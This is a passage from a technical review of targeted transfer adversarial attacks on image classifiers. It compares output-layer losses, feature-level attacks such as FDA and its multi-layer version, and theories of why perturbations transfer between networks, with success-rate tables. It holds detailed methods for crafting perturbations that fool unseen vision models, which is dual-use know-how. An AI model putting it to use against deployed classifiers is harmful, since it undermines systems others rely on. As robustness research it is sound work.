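### What is left when only the sign counts

Vanishing gradients don't shorten the steps of these attacks, which move each pixel value by the sign of its gradient. Multiplying a gradient by 0.0001 doesn't change any signs, so the step still raises the target's logit relative to the weighted mean of its rivals. If vanishing gradients do harm, they must do it some other way.

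In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) averaged 50 attacks on ResNet-50 and found that the target's lead levelled off at around 10 logits, which is probably too small for rounding to be the cause. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 − p_t, where p_t is the target's probability, rounds to zero once the lead reaches about 17 logits, and the attack then stops raising the target's logit. At a lead of 10 over only one rival class, 1 − p_t is about 0.00005, several hundred times the smallest difference that the arithmetic can register.

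Momentum is a better candidate, but only if the attack adds up raw gradients. The standard formula first divides each gradient by its total size, so a late gradient counts as much as an early one. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that equal weighting doesn't account for how informative each gradient is, and that successive steps still become very similar. However, the steps would become similar even without vanishing gradients, because with a decay factor of 1, the twentieth gradient is one of twenty equal terms and can't change the sum's direction much.

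The remaining explanation is direction. The weights q_i depend heavily on which rivals are ahead on the surrogate, since a rival three logits above another gets about 20 times its weight. In the toy example after two steps, the swan has 77% of the rivals' weight and the goose has 23%. The attack therefore mainly pushes against the surrogate's top rivals, which may not be the victim's. It can also lower the loss without adding any evidence for the target. In Weng and colleagues' runs, the logits of the target and its top rivals rose together for a few steps and then fell together, and the gap between them stayed the same.

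Weng and colleagues also ran a test that separates direction from size, although they designed it to keep the gap growing. They divided all logits by a constant T, the temperature, before computing the cross-entropy. A high T spreads the weight more evenly over the rivals, and a low one concentrates it on the leaders. T also changes the gradient's size, but scaled momentum and sign steps remove that effect. These are the targeted success rates from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121:

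| Temperature | After 20 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.2% | 19.5% |
| 1 (ordinary cross-entropy) | 27.0% | 42.7% |
| 2 | 34.2% | 67.7% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 77.8% |
| 10 | 31.6% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 30.0% | 72.3% |

Since the gradient's size has no effect, the differences must come almost entirely from its direction. At very high temperatures, the attack does little except raise the target's logit, much like an attack using the logit loss Zhao and colleagues proposed. But the benefit depends on the surrogate. In transfer from Inception v3 to DenseNet-121, the best temperature raised the success rate after 300 steps only from 1.9% to 3.3%.

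The choice of loss also matters much less in short runs, and the early tests were short. At 20 steps, ordinary cross-entropy reached 27.0%, and the best temperature added only 7 points. In the 2020 baselines, the 10-step momentum attack between the same two networks reached 3.0%. The photographs differed, but both attacks used the same loss and perturbation budget, so most of the gap probably comes from the diverse inputs and the extra steps. The poor direction that accompanies the vanishing gradient is a better explanation of why long cross-entropy attacks stall than of why the early ones failed.

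### The first repair

Li and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a distance that gets steeper near the target. The Poincaré ball is a model of curved space inside a ball of radius 1, in which distances grow without limit towards the edge. Between two points u and v, the distance is

d(u, v) = arccosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²))).

Here u is the surrogate's logits divided by the sum of their absolute values, which keeps it inside the ball. The point v stands for the target class and has 0.9999 in the target's place and zeros elsewhere. Li and colleagues use 0.9999 because a 1 would put v on the edge of the ball, infinitely far from everything. The attack minimises d(u, v).

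Along a line from the centre to the edge, the slope of the distance is 2/(1 − r²) at radius r, or about 2.7 halfway out and 100 at r = 0.99. An attack on ImageNet may never reach the steep region. If the target's logit is 30 and the other 999 logits have an average size of 1, the target's entry in u is only about 0.03, and the slope is still close to 2. Li and colleagues found that the gradient grew only mildly over 20 steps, so the main difference from cross-entropy may be that the new loss doesn't flatten out.

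They also added a triplet loss, which pushes the picture away from its original class o. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) calls the problem it addresses the "restoring effect". For positive logits, the formula simplifies to

L_trip = max(0, (z_o − z_t)/‖z‖ + γ),

where ‖z‖ is the length of the list of logits and γ is 0.007. The full loss is d(u, v) + 0.01 · L_trip. The triplet term is zero once the target leads the original class by 0.007 · ‖z‖, which is less than half a logit when ‖z‖ is 60. It therefore acts mainly early in the attack.

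Li and colleagues tested the new loss on six ordinary networks, attacking five and holding out the sixth, with 20 steps and a budget of 16 levels. With diverse inputs, attacks using cross-entropy reached the target label on the held-out network 29.1% of the time on average. The Poincaré distance raised this to 35.9%, and the triplet loss to 38.0%.

The improvement is real, but it is hard to attribute to fixing vanishing gradients. The cross-entropy attack reached the target on only 81.2% of pictures even on the ensemble it was attacking, so for nearly a fifth of them the gradient had not yet vanished. Li and colleagues' algorithm also adds raw gradients to the momentum sum without dividing them by their size. If the cross-entropy baseline kept that division, as in the standard formula, the two attacks differed in how they scaled gradients as well as in their loss.

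Zhao and colleagues later found that the advantage over cross-entropy disappeared on similar ensembles after 100 steps. They suggest that the growing gradients made the steps too large, so the attack overshot its goal. But sign steps have a fixed length, so the same objection applies to this criticism and to the theory it was meant to correct.

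## How does an attack on intermediate features work?

All the attacks described so far compute their loss from the surrogate's logits or probabilities. A feature attack keeps the same surrogate, budget and small signed steps, but computes its loss from the feature maps at an intermediate layer. The gradient runs from that layer back to the image, so the later layers don't affect it.

The logits include one number for "fire truck", but a layer in the middle of ResNet-50 produces about 200,000 numbers, none of which has a label. To attack that layer, the attacker needs a way to measure how closely its numbers resemble a fire truck's. In 2019 and 2020, Nathan Inkawhich and colleagues at Duke University published three attacks that measure this in different ways.

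### Copying one photograph

The simplest measure is the distance to a real fire truck. Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, call their version the Activation Attack. The attacker takes a photograph r of the target class, runs it through the surrogate as far as layer ℓ, and records its features f_ℓ(r). The loss is the straight-line distance between these and the features of the picture under attack:

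L(x + δ) = ‖f_ℓ(x + δ) − f_ℓ(r)‖₂.

The attack reduces this distance with the momentum rule from the 2017 competition, taking ten steps of a tenth of the budget each. The photograph r comes from a small library, with 100 examples per class in the tests on small images and 20 per class on ImageNet. The attack picks the example whose features are furthest from those of the original picture, perhaps on the assumption that an extreme example lies deep inside its class.

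This loss does not use a label. The attack depends on the victim having learned similar features and related them to its classes in a similar way. Earlier work gave some reason to doubt this would happen. Sabour and colleagues had brought the features of unrelated pictures very close together without visibly changing the pictures, but the results transferred poorly as targeted attacks.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, the Activation Attack reached the target much more often than the momentum attack. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, ResNet-50 as the victim and a budget of 0.07 (about 18 levels), it succeeded on 75.1% of pictures, compared with 42.5% for the momentum attack. With VGG19 as the surrogate, the figures were 55.6% and 37.7%. Chance hits are more likely than on ImageNet because there are only nine wrong labels, but an attack that caused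 errors on 91% of pictures without regard to the target would still hit it on only about 10%.

The results varied a good deal with the layer. According to the layer list in the supplement to the paper by Inkawhich and colleagues, the best layer for DenseNet-121 was the end of the last convolutional block, with little more than the averaging and the final layer after it.

On ImageNet, the Activation Attack lost most of its advantage in reaching the target class. Inkawhich and colleagues ran the attack from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 on 15,000 photographs, again with a budget of 0.07. It caused errors on 80.6% of photographs, against 47.8% for the momentum attack, but reached the target on only 2.57%, against 2.25%. The target class accounted for 3.2% of the Activation Attack's errors and 4.7% of the momentum attack's.

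The attack usually failed on the surrogate too. Of the pictures that the surrogate classified as the target, the victim also classified 8.6% as the target. Since the victim did so for only 2.57% of all pictures, the surrogate can have done so for at most 30%. In at least 70% of cases, copying the fire truck's features did not produce the label "fire truck" even on the network that supplied the features.

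### What one photograph leaves out

Inkawhich and colleagues offered two reasons for the drop. First, the ImageNet networks misclassified about a quarter of their ordinary test pictures, compared with 5% to 7% for the CIFAR-10 networks, and less accurate networks probably agree less about where the classes lie. This may explain some of the poor transfer, but it can't explain failure on the surrogate. The second reason, which can explain that failure, is that no layer of the ImageNet network separated the classes well. They found this by measuring the angles between feature maps of pictures from the same class and from different classes. Moving a picture's features towards those of one fire truck therefore need not bring them into a region full of fire trucks. They suggested aiming for the average of many examples instead.

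Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, blamed the way the attack measures distance. A feature map records where a pattern occurs in the picture, and the Activation Attack compares the maps position by position. Suppose a map for ladders has two positions. The attacked picture has the values 5 and 0, with a ladder on the left, and the fire truck photograph has 0 and 5, with the same ladder on the right. The distance between them is about 7.1, although both contain one ladder. Choosing the furthest photograph makes this worse, because it favours photographs in which the object is in a different place.

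Their replacement compares statistics that ignore position. One version matches the mean and variance of each map, which are identical for the two ladders. The version that worked best multiplies the values of every pair of maps at each position, averages the products over all positions, and matches those averages. Gao and colleagues tested both on 5,000 photographs with 20 steps and the same budget of 0.07.

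| Attack | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 2.44% | 3.96% |
| Activation Attack | 1.78% | 1.96% |
| Matching means and variances | 4.22% | 3.92% |
| Matching products of maps | 6.08% | 7.36% |

In this test the Activation Attack did worse than momentum. Ignoring position roughly tripled its success rate, so the objection has some force, but 6% or 7% is still low. All these figures are for random targets. When the target was each photograph's runner-up label, the Activation Attack succeeded 18.9% of the time from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, and the best new version succeeded 38.0% of the time. When the target was the lowest-ranked label, the new version succeeded 1.7% of the time.

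The remaining weakness is that the attack copies everything in a single photograph of a fire truck, including the street, the sky and perhaps a crowd. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) likewise criticises the attack for depending on the examples chosen.

### Learning what the class has in common

The Feature Distribution Attack (FDA) uses a small classifier instead of the photograph. Inkawhich and colleagues run the ImageNet training set through the surrogate up to layer ℓ and train the classifier, which is much shallower than the surrogate, on the resulting features. It outputs the probability that the features belong to one class, such as fire truck. The surrogate's weights stay fixed during this training. Each combination of layer and class needs its own classifier.

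A toy example shows why this could help. Suppose that a layer has only three features, which measure red paint, ladders and grass, and that the fire truck in the chosen photograph is parked on a lawn. Grass appears in pictures with and without fire trucks, so a trained classifier gives it no weight. Let its score be

s = −8 + 0.8 · red + 1.0 · ladder + 0 · grass,

which it turns into the probability 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). The budget allows the attacker to move the features a total distance of 6.

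| | Red | Ladder | Grass | Probability of "fire truck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose photograph | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.07% |
| Fire truck photograph | 8 | 6 | 9 | 98.8% |
| Goose, moved 6 units towards the photograph | 4.8 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 29% |
| Goose, moved 6 units in the classifier's direction | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 62% |

Copying the photograph uses part of the budget to add grass. The example makes FDA look more effective than it is, because it uses the same classifier to guide the attack and evaluate the result, and because a real attacker can change features only by changing pixels. The general point should still hold as long as the classifier has learned what fire trucks have in common.

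### Three objectives

Write g_t(x) for the probability that the small classifier for class t gives to the features of picture x at the chosen layer. Plain FDA looks for the perturbation that maximises

g_t(x + δ).

The second version also pushes down the probability of the original class o, and so needs a classifier for that class too:

λ · g_t(x + δ) − (1 − λ) · g_o(x + δ), with λ = 0.8.

The third adds *feature disruption*, a reward for changing the features in any direction:

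g_t(x + δ) + η · ‖f_ℓ(x + δ) − f_ℓ(x)‖₂ / ‖f_ℓ(x)‖₂, with η = 0.000001.

With that weight, doubling every feature would raise the objective by only one millionth, yet this version was clearly the best of the three. A likely explanation is the same vanishing gradient that affects cross-entropy. As g_t approaches 1, its gradient shrinks towards zero. The attack rescales every gradient and then uses only the signs, so the direction of the step depends on whichever term has the larger gradient, even if both are tiny. The disruption term may therefore have no effect in the early steps and determine the direction once the classifier is nearly certain.

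Each of the ten steps uses a single network that maps pixels to one probability, which the attacker builds by cutting the surrogate off after layer ℓ and attaching the small classifier for the target class. The attacker feeds in the current picture and computes the negative logarithm of that probability, adjusted for any extra term in the objective. They backpropagate this loss through the small classifier and the lower part of the surrogate to get its gradient at the pixels. They then apply the MI-FGSM update with a step size of a tenth of the budget, or 1.6 levels.

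### Hundreds of small classifiers

Most of the computation comes before the attack, because each class needs its own classifier at each layer. Inkawhich and colleagues examined 14 layers each of DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 and 10 of VGG19, so covering all 1,000 classes would have required 38,000 classifiers. They therefore began with ten classes picked at random, including "goose", "hippo", "parachute" and "fire truck", which required 380.

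The classifiers were fairly large. Each had two hidden layers of 200 units, and every unit in the first hidden layer took all the features as input. The layers that proved best in DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 output 1,024 maps of 14 by 14, or 200,704 values. At those layers, a classifier's first hidden layer alone has about 40 million weights, more than the whole of ResNet-50.

An attacker whose only target class is "fire truck" needs one of these classifiers, or two to also suppress a single known source class. Once trained, a classifier can be reused for any number of photographs, and each attack takes about as long as an output-layer attack with the same number of steps.

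### From ten classes to a thousand

In the ten-class test, Inkawhich and colleagues attacked validation photographs from the ten classes, targeting each of the other nine classes in turn, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They repeated this for every layer and all six pairings of the three networks. The baselines were random-start PGD, the momentum attack and the Activation Attack.

All three versions of FDA reached the target more often than any baseline. The version with feature disruption did best, and the plain version did worst of the three. At the best layer, the version with disruption reached the target on average 34% of the time with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, 18% with ResNet-50 and only 2.3% with VGG19, so a good feature loss doesn't make up for a poor surrogate. The Activation Attack often caused more errors than plain FDA but reached the target less often. Since both attacks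 used intermediate layers, moving the loss away from the output can't fully explain FDA's success. How the attack represents the target class also matters.

Inkawhich and colleagues had picked the layers in a small test with ten classes. They then trained classifiers for all 1,000 classes at the best layer of DenseNet-121 and of ResNet-50, and gave each photograph a random target. They no longer used VGG19 as a surrogate but kept it as a victim. The table gives targeted success rates, averaged over four random sets of 10,000 photographs, with a standard deviation below one percentage point.

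| Attack | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 to VGG19 | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 2.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Plain FDA | 18.1% | 15.5% | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| FDA, original class pushed down | 23.4% | 21.7% | 15.9% | 10.2% |
| FDA with feature disruption | 30.9% | 29.0% | 24.3% | 15.9% |

The three versions ranked in the same order for every pair, and the best one succeeded 8 to 21 times as often as the momentum attack. It also succeeded twelve times as often from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 as the Activation Attack had in 2019, with a slightly smaller budget.

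### Several layers, and the output as well

After an FDA attack, the small classifier can assign a probability near 1 that the image has the features of a fire truck, while the surrogate as a whole still returns another label. In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) attached classifiers at many depths and found that the probability of the target class rose in the middle layers, then fell sharply in the last few, in both the surrogate and the victim.

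They tried two remedies, which an attacker can combine. One is to attach classifiers at N layers instead of one and add up their objectives. The other brings back the surrogate's own output. With both, the attack maximises

(1/N) · Σ_ℓ [g_ℓ(x + δ) + η · D_ℓ(x + δ)] + γ · ln p_t(x + δ).

Here g_ℓ is the probability from the target class's classifier at layer ℓ, D_ℓ is the relative change in that layer's features, and p_t is the surrogate's own probability for the target. The last term is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed. Its weight γ is only 0.0001, but as with feature disruption, the term's effect isn't necessarily small.

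Inkawhich and colleagues chose the layers with a greedy search. They considered 14 layers of ResNet-50, which allow 2,002 different sets of five, but the search needs only 60 trials. It tries each layer alone on 200 held-out photographs and keeps the best, then tries adding each remaining layer to it, and so on. The gains levelled off at about five layers. For ResNet-50, all five came from the second and third of its four stages. For DenseNet-121, the search also picked one layer from the last block, as its fourth choice.

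The results cover the eight pairs of networks whose output-layer baselines appear in the previous section, with the same budget and number of steps and again 75,000 attacks behind each figure. All the FDA columns include feature disruption. These are the targeted success rates:

| Surrogate | Victim | Momentum | FDA, one layer | FDA, five layers | One layer + cross-entropy | Five layers + cross-entropy |
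|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 3.0% | 19.4% | 38.6% | 40.3% | 57.9% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 1.5% | 13.6% | 31.0% | 24.9% | 43.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | 3.2% | 17.1% | 29.7% | 42.3% | 51.6% |
| ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | 0.1% | 7.1% | 15.1% | 13.2% | 22.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 2.3% | 20.4% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 50.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | 1.3% | 20.6% | 44.4% | 32.7% | 48.0% |
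| DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-201 | 5.5% | 35.3% | 68.2% | 65.3% | 77.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 | 1.0% | 10.7% | 22.4% | 16.9% | 24.4% |

The full attack, transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, produced the target label on 57.9% of images and caused errors on 90.9%. Nearly two thirds of the errors therefore carried the target label, compared with about one in fifteen for the momentum attack.

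For two of the pairs in the table, the attack had already been adjusted to the network it was tested on, because the greedy search for ResNet-50 used DenseNet-121 as its trial victim and the search for DenseNet-121 used ResNet-50. This probably made little difference, since the other six pairs improved by similar factors without such an adjustment.

The rates in the one-layer column are also lower than those in the earlier FDA paper. The rate was 19.4% rather than 24.3% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, and 20.4% rather than 30.9% in the other direction. The small classifiers had a different design, and the search had selected a different layer for DenseNet-121. Some of the gain from the extra layers may only make up for the lower one-layer rates. Using five layers still gave much higher rates than the earlier paper reported, even without cross-entropy.

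### How much of this is still a feature attack?

The most successful attack in the table includes an output-layer loss. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim, adding cross-entropy to a single-layer feature loss raised success from 19.4% to 40.3%, slightly more than adding four further layers did. Cross-entropy alone, in the momentum attack, reached 3.0%, so the two losses together achieved much more than the sum of their separate results. A plausible explanation is that the feature loss moves the image into a region that other networks also associate with the target, and the output loss then makes the last layers return the target label.

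Crediting this result to either the features or the output term alone would be misleading. An attack on five layers without any cross-entropy reached 38.6%, about thirteen times the momentum attack's rate. On that evidence, a pure feature attack far outperformed the output-layer attacks in the same test. However, both kinds of attack had only ten steps, and the momentum attack didn't use diverse inputs.

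A layer near the output can partly replace the output term. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, attacks on one, two and three layers succeeded 20.4%, 22.3% and 22.2% of the time. Adding a fourth layer, from the last block, raised the rate to 43.7%. When the objective already included cross-entropy, adding the same layer raised the rate by only about 8 points.

Adding cross-entropy also helps more when the networks are closely related. Combined with one feature layer, it gained 30 points when transferring from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201 and 25 from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, but only 11 or 12 on VGG-16 and 6 on MobileNetV2. One would expect this if the last layers' directions are more specific to a family of networks than those of the middle layers.

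Adding the cross-entropy term lowered the untargeted error rate. In the one-layer attack from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, it fell from 90.3% to 84.4% even as targeted success doubled. An attacker who only wants the classifier to make mistakes would do better to leave the term out.

### Paying in data and training

The multi-layer attack uses smaller classifiers than the original FDA. Each has two convolutional layers of 128 filters and a final unit. For a layer with 1,024 maps of 14 by 14, a classifier has about 1.3 million weights, a thirtieth as many as in the original design. Training takes 8,000 rounds of 64 images, half of them from the target class on average. ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class, so each target-class image is used around 200 times.

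Training a single classifier takes very little compute, as Inkawhich and colleagues say, and an attacker with one target needs only five. Drawing targets at random from the whole label set requires 5,000 classifiers per surrogate. At 512,000 images each, training them amounts to about 2,000 passes through the training set, unless the classifiers share the computation of features. The training can run in parallel, however.

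Zhao and colleagues describe attacks of this kind as resource-intensive, an objection that led to the longer output-layer attacks examined in a later section. Reviewers of the multi-layer paper had raised similar points before it was published. In the reports that NeurIPS (2020) released with the paper, one reviewer called the comparison with the momentum attack unfair, because FDA uses the surrogate's training data and the momentum attack needs only the trained network. Access to that data is a considerable advantage when the victim was trained on the same photographs. The reviewer accepted most of the authors' reply, and the paper does include tests with different training data. But the main table doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from attacking features and how much comes from having a million labelled photographs to learn them from.

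### One network against five

Ensembles are the other resource-intensive way to improve transfer, and they need no feature classifiers. Inkawhich and colleagues compared the two approaches by adding more feature layers of a single surrogate to the feature attack and more networks to a momentum attack on the output. The ensemble grew to five equally weighted networks, added in this order: the surrogate, DenseNet-161, ResNet-101, VGG19 and ResNet-34.

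The multi-layer attack with cross-entropy stayed well ahead of the ensemble for nearly every pair and ensemble size, although it used only one network and the ensemble used up to five. The ensemble's larger gains mostly came when it added a network with an architecture similar to the victim's. Against VGG-16, for example, an ensemble that started from DenseNet-121 improved sharply when it added VGG19, and against ResNet-50 it improved most when it added the two ResNets. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture can't count on such a match.

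Ensembles might do better with more than the 10 steps they had in this test. In 2016, Liu and colleagues' targeted attack with a four-network ensemble succeeded against ResNet-50 on nearly half of the pictures, though it used 100 steps and made larger changes to the pictures. An attacker could also use feature losses on several networks at once, but Inkawhich and colleagues left that for later work.

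When the ban on queries was relaxed, the full attack's success rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 rose from 57.9% to 70.5% with 100 queries to the victim per picture, and to 92.9% with 2,000.

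## Why would features from the middle of a network transfer better than its output?

Inkawhich and colleagues build on their idea that a network's early layers learn features for the task, while its later layers learn features specific to that network. Between them is a turning point, where the features can already tell the classes apart but the network has not yet adapted them to its own way of producing labels. Layers before this point don't yet represent a class such as fire truck, and layers well past it represent the class in a form that other networks may not share. The best layer to attack should therefore be at the turning point.

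In their ten-class test, the best layer in DenseNet-121 was at the end of the third of four blocks. In ResNet-50 it was the fifth of six units in the third of four stages, and in VGG-19 it was the fourteenth of sixteen convolutional layers. All three are roughly three quarters of the way through their networks (42 of 58 block layers in DenseNet-121, 12 of 16 units in ResNet-50, and 14 of 19 layers with weights in VGG-19).

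These layers worked best regardless of which network was the victim. Success rose and fell with depth in the same way for attacks from DenseNet-121 on ResNet-50 as for those on VGG-19. We would expect this if the depth at which success peaks depends only on the surrogate. An attacker can therefore find the best layer by attacking a second network of their own, then use that layer against a hidden one.

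The same test provides the clearest evidence that depth matters. Inkawhich and colleagues ran FDA, which pushes a layer's features towards the target class, at each chosen depth up to and including the logits. They kept the loss, number of steps and perturbation budget the same, and attacks on the middle layers transferred best. The small classifiers differed in size, because a middle layer supplies about 200,000 inputs and the logits only 1,000, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. To explain why the middle layers worked best, they relied on four measurements.

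### Following a picture through both networks

*Disruption* is the change in the target class's probability at layer ℓ, as the small classifier g_ℓ for that layer and class estimates it:

disruption_ℓ = g_ℓ(x + δ) − g_ℓ(x).

If the fire truck classifier gives a goose photograph a fire truck probability of 1% before the attack and 81% after it, the disruption is 80 percentage points. Inkawhich and colleagues had trained such classifiers on all three networks, so they could follow one altered picture through the surrogate and then the victim.

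Attacks on the earliest layers disrupted the early layers most, and the effect faded with depth. These attacks still caused many errors, so the changes grew through the network, but not towards the target class. Attacks on the last layers disrupted the surrogate's last layers but often disrupted the victim's much less. Only attacks on the best layers strongly disrupted both networks throughout.

In the follow-up paper on several layers, Inkawhich and colleagues repeated the measurement on 5,000 images per attack. The momentum attack hardly changed the surrogate's early layers and disrupted the victim very little at any layer. Single-layer FDA disrupted the middle layers of both networks far more. But its effect was clearly larger in the surrogate than in the victim, even at layers the attack had not used, so attacking the middle reduces overfitting to the surrogate without removing it.

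A high disruption value at the surrogate's attacked layer shows only that the optimisation worked, because the attack maximised the same classifier that measures disruption there. The victim's figures are better evidence because the attack never used the victim's classifiers. Near the victim's output, though, disruption is almost the same thing as targeted success, so it describes the transfer more than it explains it.

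### Agreement with the output

If later layers adapt features to one network, the small classifiers should agree more and more with that network's own output. To measure this, Inkawhich and colleagues took the ten classifiers at a layer, one per class, and turned their raw scores into probabilities P(c) with a softmax. They did the same with the surrogate's ten matching logits to get Q(c). The discrepancy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

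D(P‖Q) = Σ_c P(c) · ln(P(c) / Q(c)).

The discrepancy is zero when the layer's classifiers and the network's output agree exactly. Suppose the network's output gives three classes probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%. A layer whose classifiers give 50%, 30% and 20% has a discrepancy of about 0.52, and one whose classifiers give 85%, 10% and 5% has a discrepancy of about 0.02.

Agreement, averaged over 500 pictures, was low in the early layers and high in the late ones. In each network, the best layer to attack was just before agreement rose sharply. Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that classifiers beyond that point begin to overfit the architecture.

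The same curve can also be explained another way. An accurate network's output mostly agrees with the true labels, so a layer's classifiers will agree with that output more as they get better at recognising the classes, and this improvement need not be specific to one network. A more direct test would compare the surrogate's layers with the output of a different network. If agreement with the surrogate's own output kept rising past the turning point while agreement with the other network's output stalled, the features would be becoming specific to the surrogate.

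### Where the classifiers look, and how far apart the classes are

A saliency map marks the pixels that affect a score most. Inkawhich and colleagues made such maps with SmoothGrad, which averages the score's gradient over several noisy copies of an image. In DenseNet-121, the classifiers at early layers responded to large areas spread over the whole image. Those near the best layers responded to particular regions, the same ones that mattered to the final output. A perturbation aimed at such a layer would therefore change the parts of the image that decide the label. This evidence comes from inspecting a handful of images, so it illustrates the hypothesis but tests it only weakly.

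*Separability* measures how far apart the classes lie at a given layer. Inkawhich and colleagues ran FDA with tiny steps of 0.00005, about a hundredth of one pixel level, and counted the steps until the small classifier was 99.9% sure of a class. Then

separability = (average steps to another class) − (average steps to the picture's own class).

If a goose photograph needs 20 steps to be confidently classified as a goose and 120 to be confidently classified as a fire truck, it contributes the difference, 100 steps, to the measure of separation. Every layer showed some separation, even those close to the input. DenseNet-121, the best surrogate, generally showed the most, and VGG-19 showed by far the least.

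Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that separation between classes helps because it leaves less doubt about which class the features are moving towards. That is plausible, but one could also have expected separation to hurt, because classes that are further apart take more steps to reach and the budget limits how far an attack can go. If the best surrogate had turned out to have the least separation, the shorter distance could have explained that too.

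### VGG-19 as a test case

VGG-19 has a best layer like the other two networks, yet attacks from it rarely produced the target class. Against ResNet-50, FDA from that layer had an error rate 15 percentage points higher than the best baseline, but a targeted success rate only about 2 points higher. Having a best layer is evidently not enough for targeted transfer.

The other measurements are consistent with this failure. Attacks from VGG-19 disrupted a victim's layers by at most about 40 points, while attacks from the other two surrogates reached about 80. VGG-19 also separated its classes poorly, so an attack on it may not have had a clear direction to follow.

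However, VGG-19 was easy to attack. The best version of FDA carried labels from DenseNet-121 to VGG-19 almost as often as to ResNet-50, so VGG-19 must respond to much of what DenseNet-121 treats as evidence for a class. If shared features were the whole explanation, transfer should work about equally well in both directions. A fuller explanation must also cover why one network's gradient leads to those features and another's does not. Low separability is a possible reason, but the comparison includes only three networks, and VGG-19 differs from the other two in many other ways, such as having no skip connections.

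### Does the best layer stay put?

The turning point may not be a fixed property of the surrogate. When Inkawhich and colleagues used new classifiers in the follow-up paper, the best single layer of ResNet-50 didn't change, but DenseNet-121's moved six layers earlier, from the end of the third block to that block's eighteenth layer. Since the network and its training data were the same, either the best layer depends partly on how the attacker models the features, or the peak is broad enough for small differences to move it.

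The search also picked a different layer when the surrogate learned an easier task. For a ResNet-50 trained on 15 broad categories such as "fish" and "bird", it picked the first unit of the fourth stage, two units later than before. This doesn't contradict the hypothesis, since a network trained on another task may well have another turning point. But the hypothesis doesn't predict the direction of the shift, and one might have guessed that the turning point would come earlier because fewer categories would need less preparation.

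### Why adding the output back helped

Adding the surrogate's cross-entropy loss to single-layer FDA doubled the targeted success rate when transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. If the last layers' directions were useful only on the surrogate, adding this loss should not have helped.

Inkawhich and colleagues use the agreement measurement to reconcile the two results. At the best layer, the small classifiers agree only weakly with the surrogate's output, which fits the late fall in the target's probability described earlier. Adding the cross-entropy term corrected this, keeping disruption high through the surrogate's last layers and, more importantly, raising it in the victim's last layers too.

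So the low agreement that they first saw as an advantage is also a weakness. Both views can be right if the output loss alone leaves the perturbation too much freedom. Many perturbations may raise the surrogate's target logit while barely changing its middle layers, and most of these would work on no other network. Requiring fire truck features in the middle layers as well would exclude most of them, and what remains of the output's direction can then be useful. On this reading, the last layers are only partly specific to the surrogate.

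Support for this explanation comes from one exception, in which adding cross-entropy to the five-layer attack lowered targeted success from 45.5% to about 37%. The victim had learned 15 broad categories and the surrogate all 1,000 classes. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the two networks' decision boundaries then differ too much for the surrogate's output to be a useful guide.

### Useful features that people cannot see

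A better-known theory explains why adversarial examples transfer at all, without reference to layers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that predict the label well. Networks learn these patterns because training rewards anything that improves accuracy, and a small perturbation can reverse them.

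For a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is any function that turns a picture into a number. It is *useful* if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over pictures. It is *robustly useful* if that still holds after the worst perturbation within the budget:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A useful feature that fails this test for every γ, including zero, is *non-robust*. Suppose a feature for ear shape averages 1 and an attacker can lower it by 0.2. The average is still 0.8, so the feature is robust. If a feature for a faint texture averages 0.5 and the attacker can lower it by 2, the average falls to −1.5. The feature now points to the wrong class, so it is non-robust.

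To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed every CIFAR-10 training picture until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, almost every label looked wrong. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, the target was always the next class on the list after the picture's true class, so each kind of object was consistently paired with the same wrong label. A network trained on those pictures still classified 43.7% of the test photographs correctly.

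Adversarial examples should transfer between separately trained networks if those networks learn many of the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the harder set, made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from this set, and the pattern held for targeted attacks. The theory predicts this correlation, but five data points are weak evidence for it.

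Ilyas and colleagues made their perturbations with an ordinary output-layer loss, and other networks could learn the target classes from them. The output's gradient must therefore carry some class information that isn't specific to the surrogate, which conflicts with a strict version of the turning-point hypothesis. Perhaps each image carries only a little of this information. Training can combine it over thousands of examples, while a transfer attack has to succeed with one. Attacking the middle of the network might then put more of the perturbation budget into features that networks share. That would make the two theories compatible, though none of these experiments measured it directly.

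### Replies to the theory

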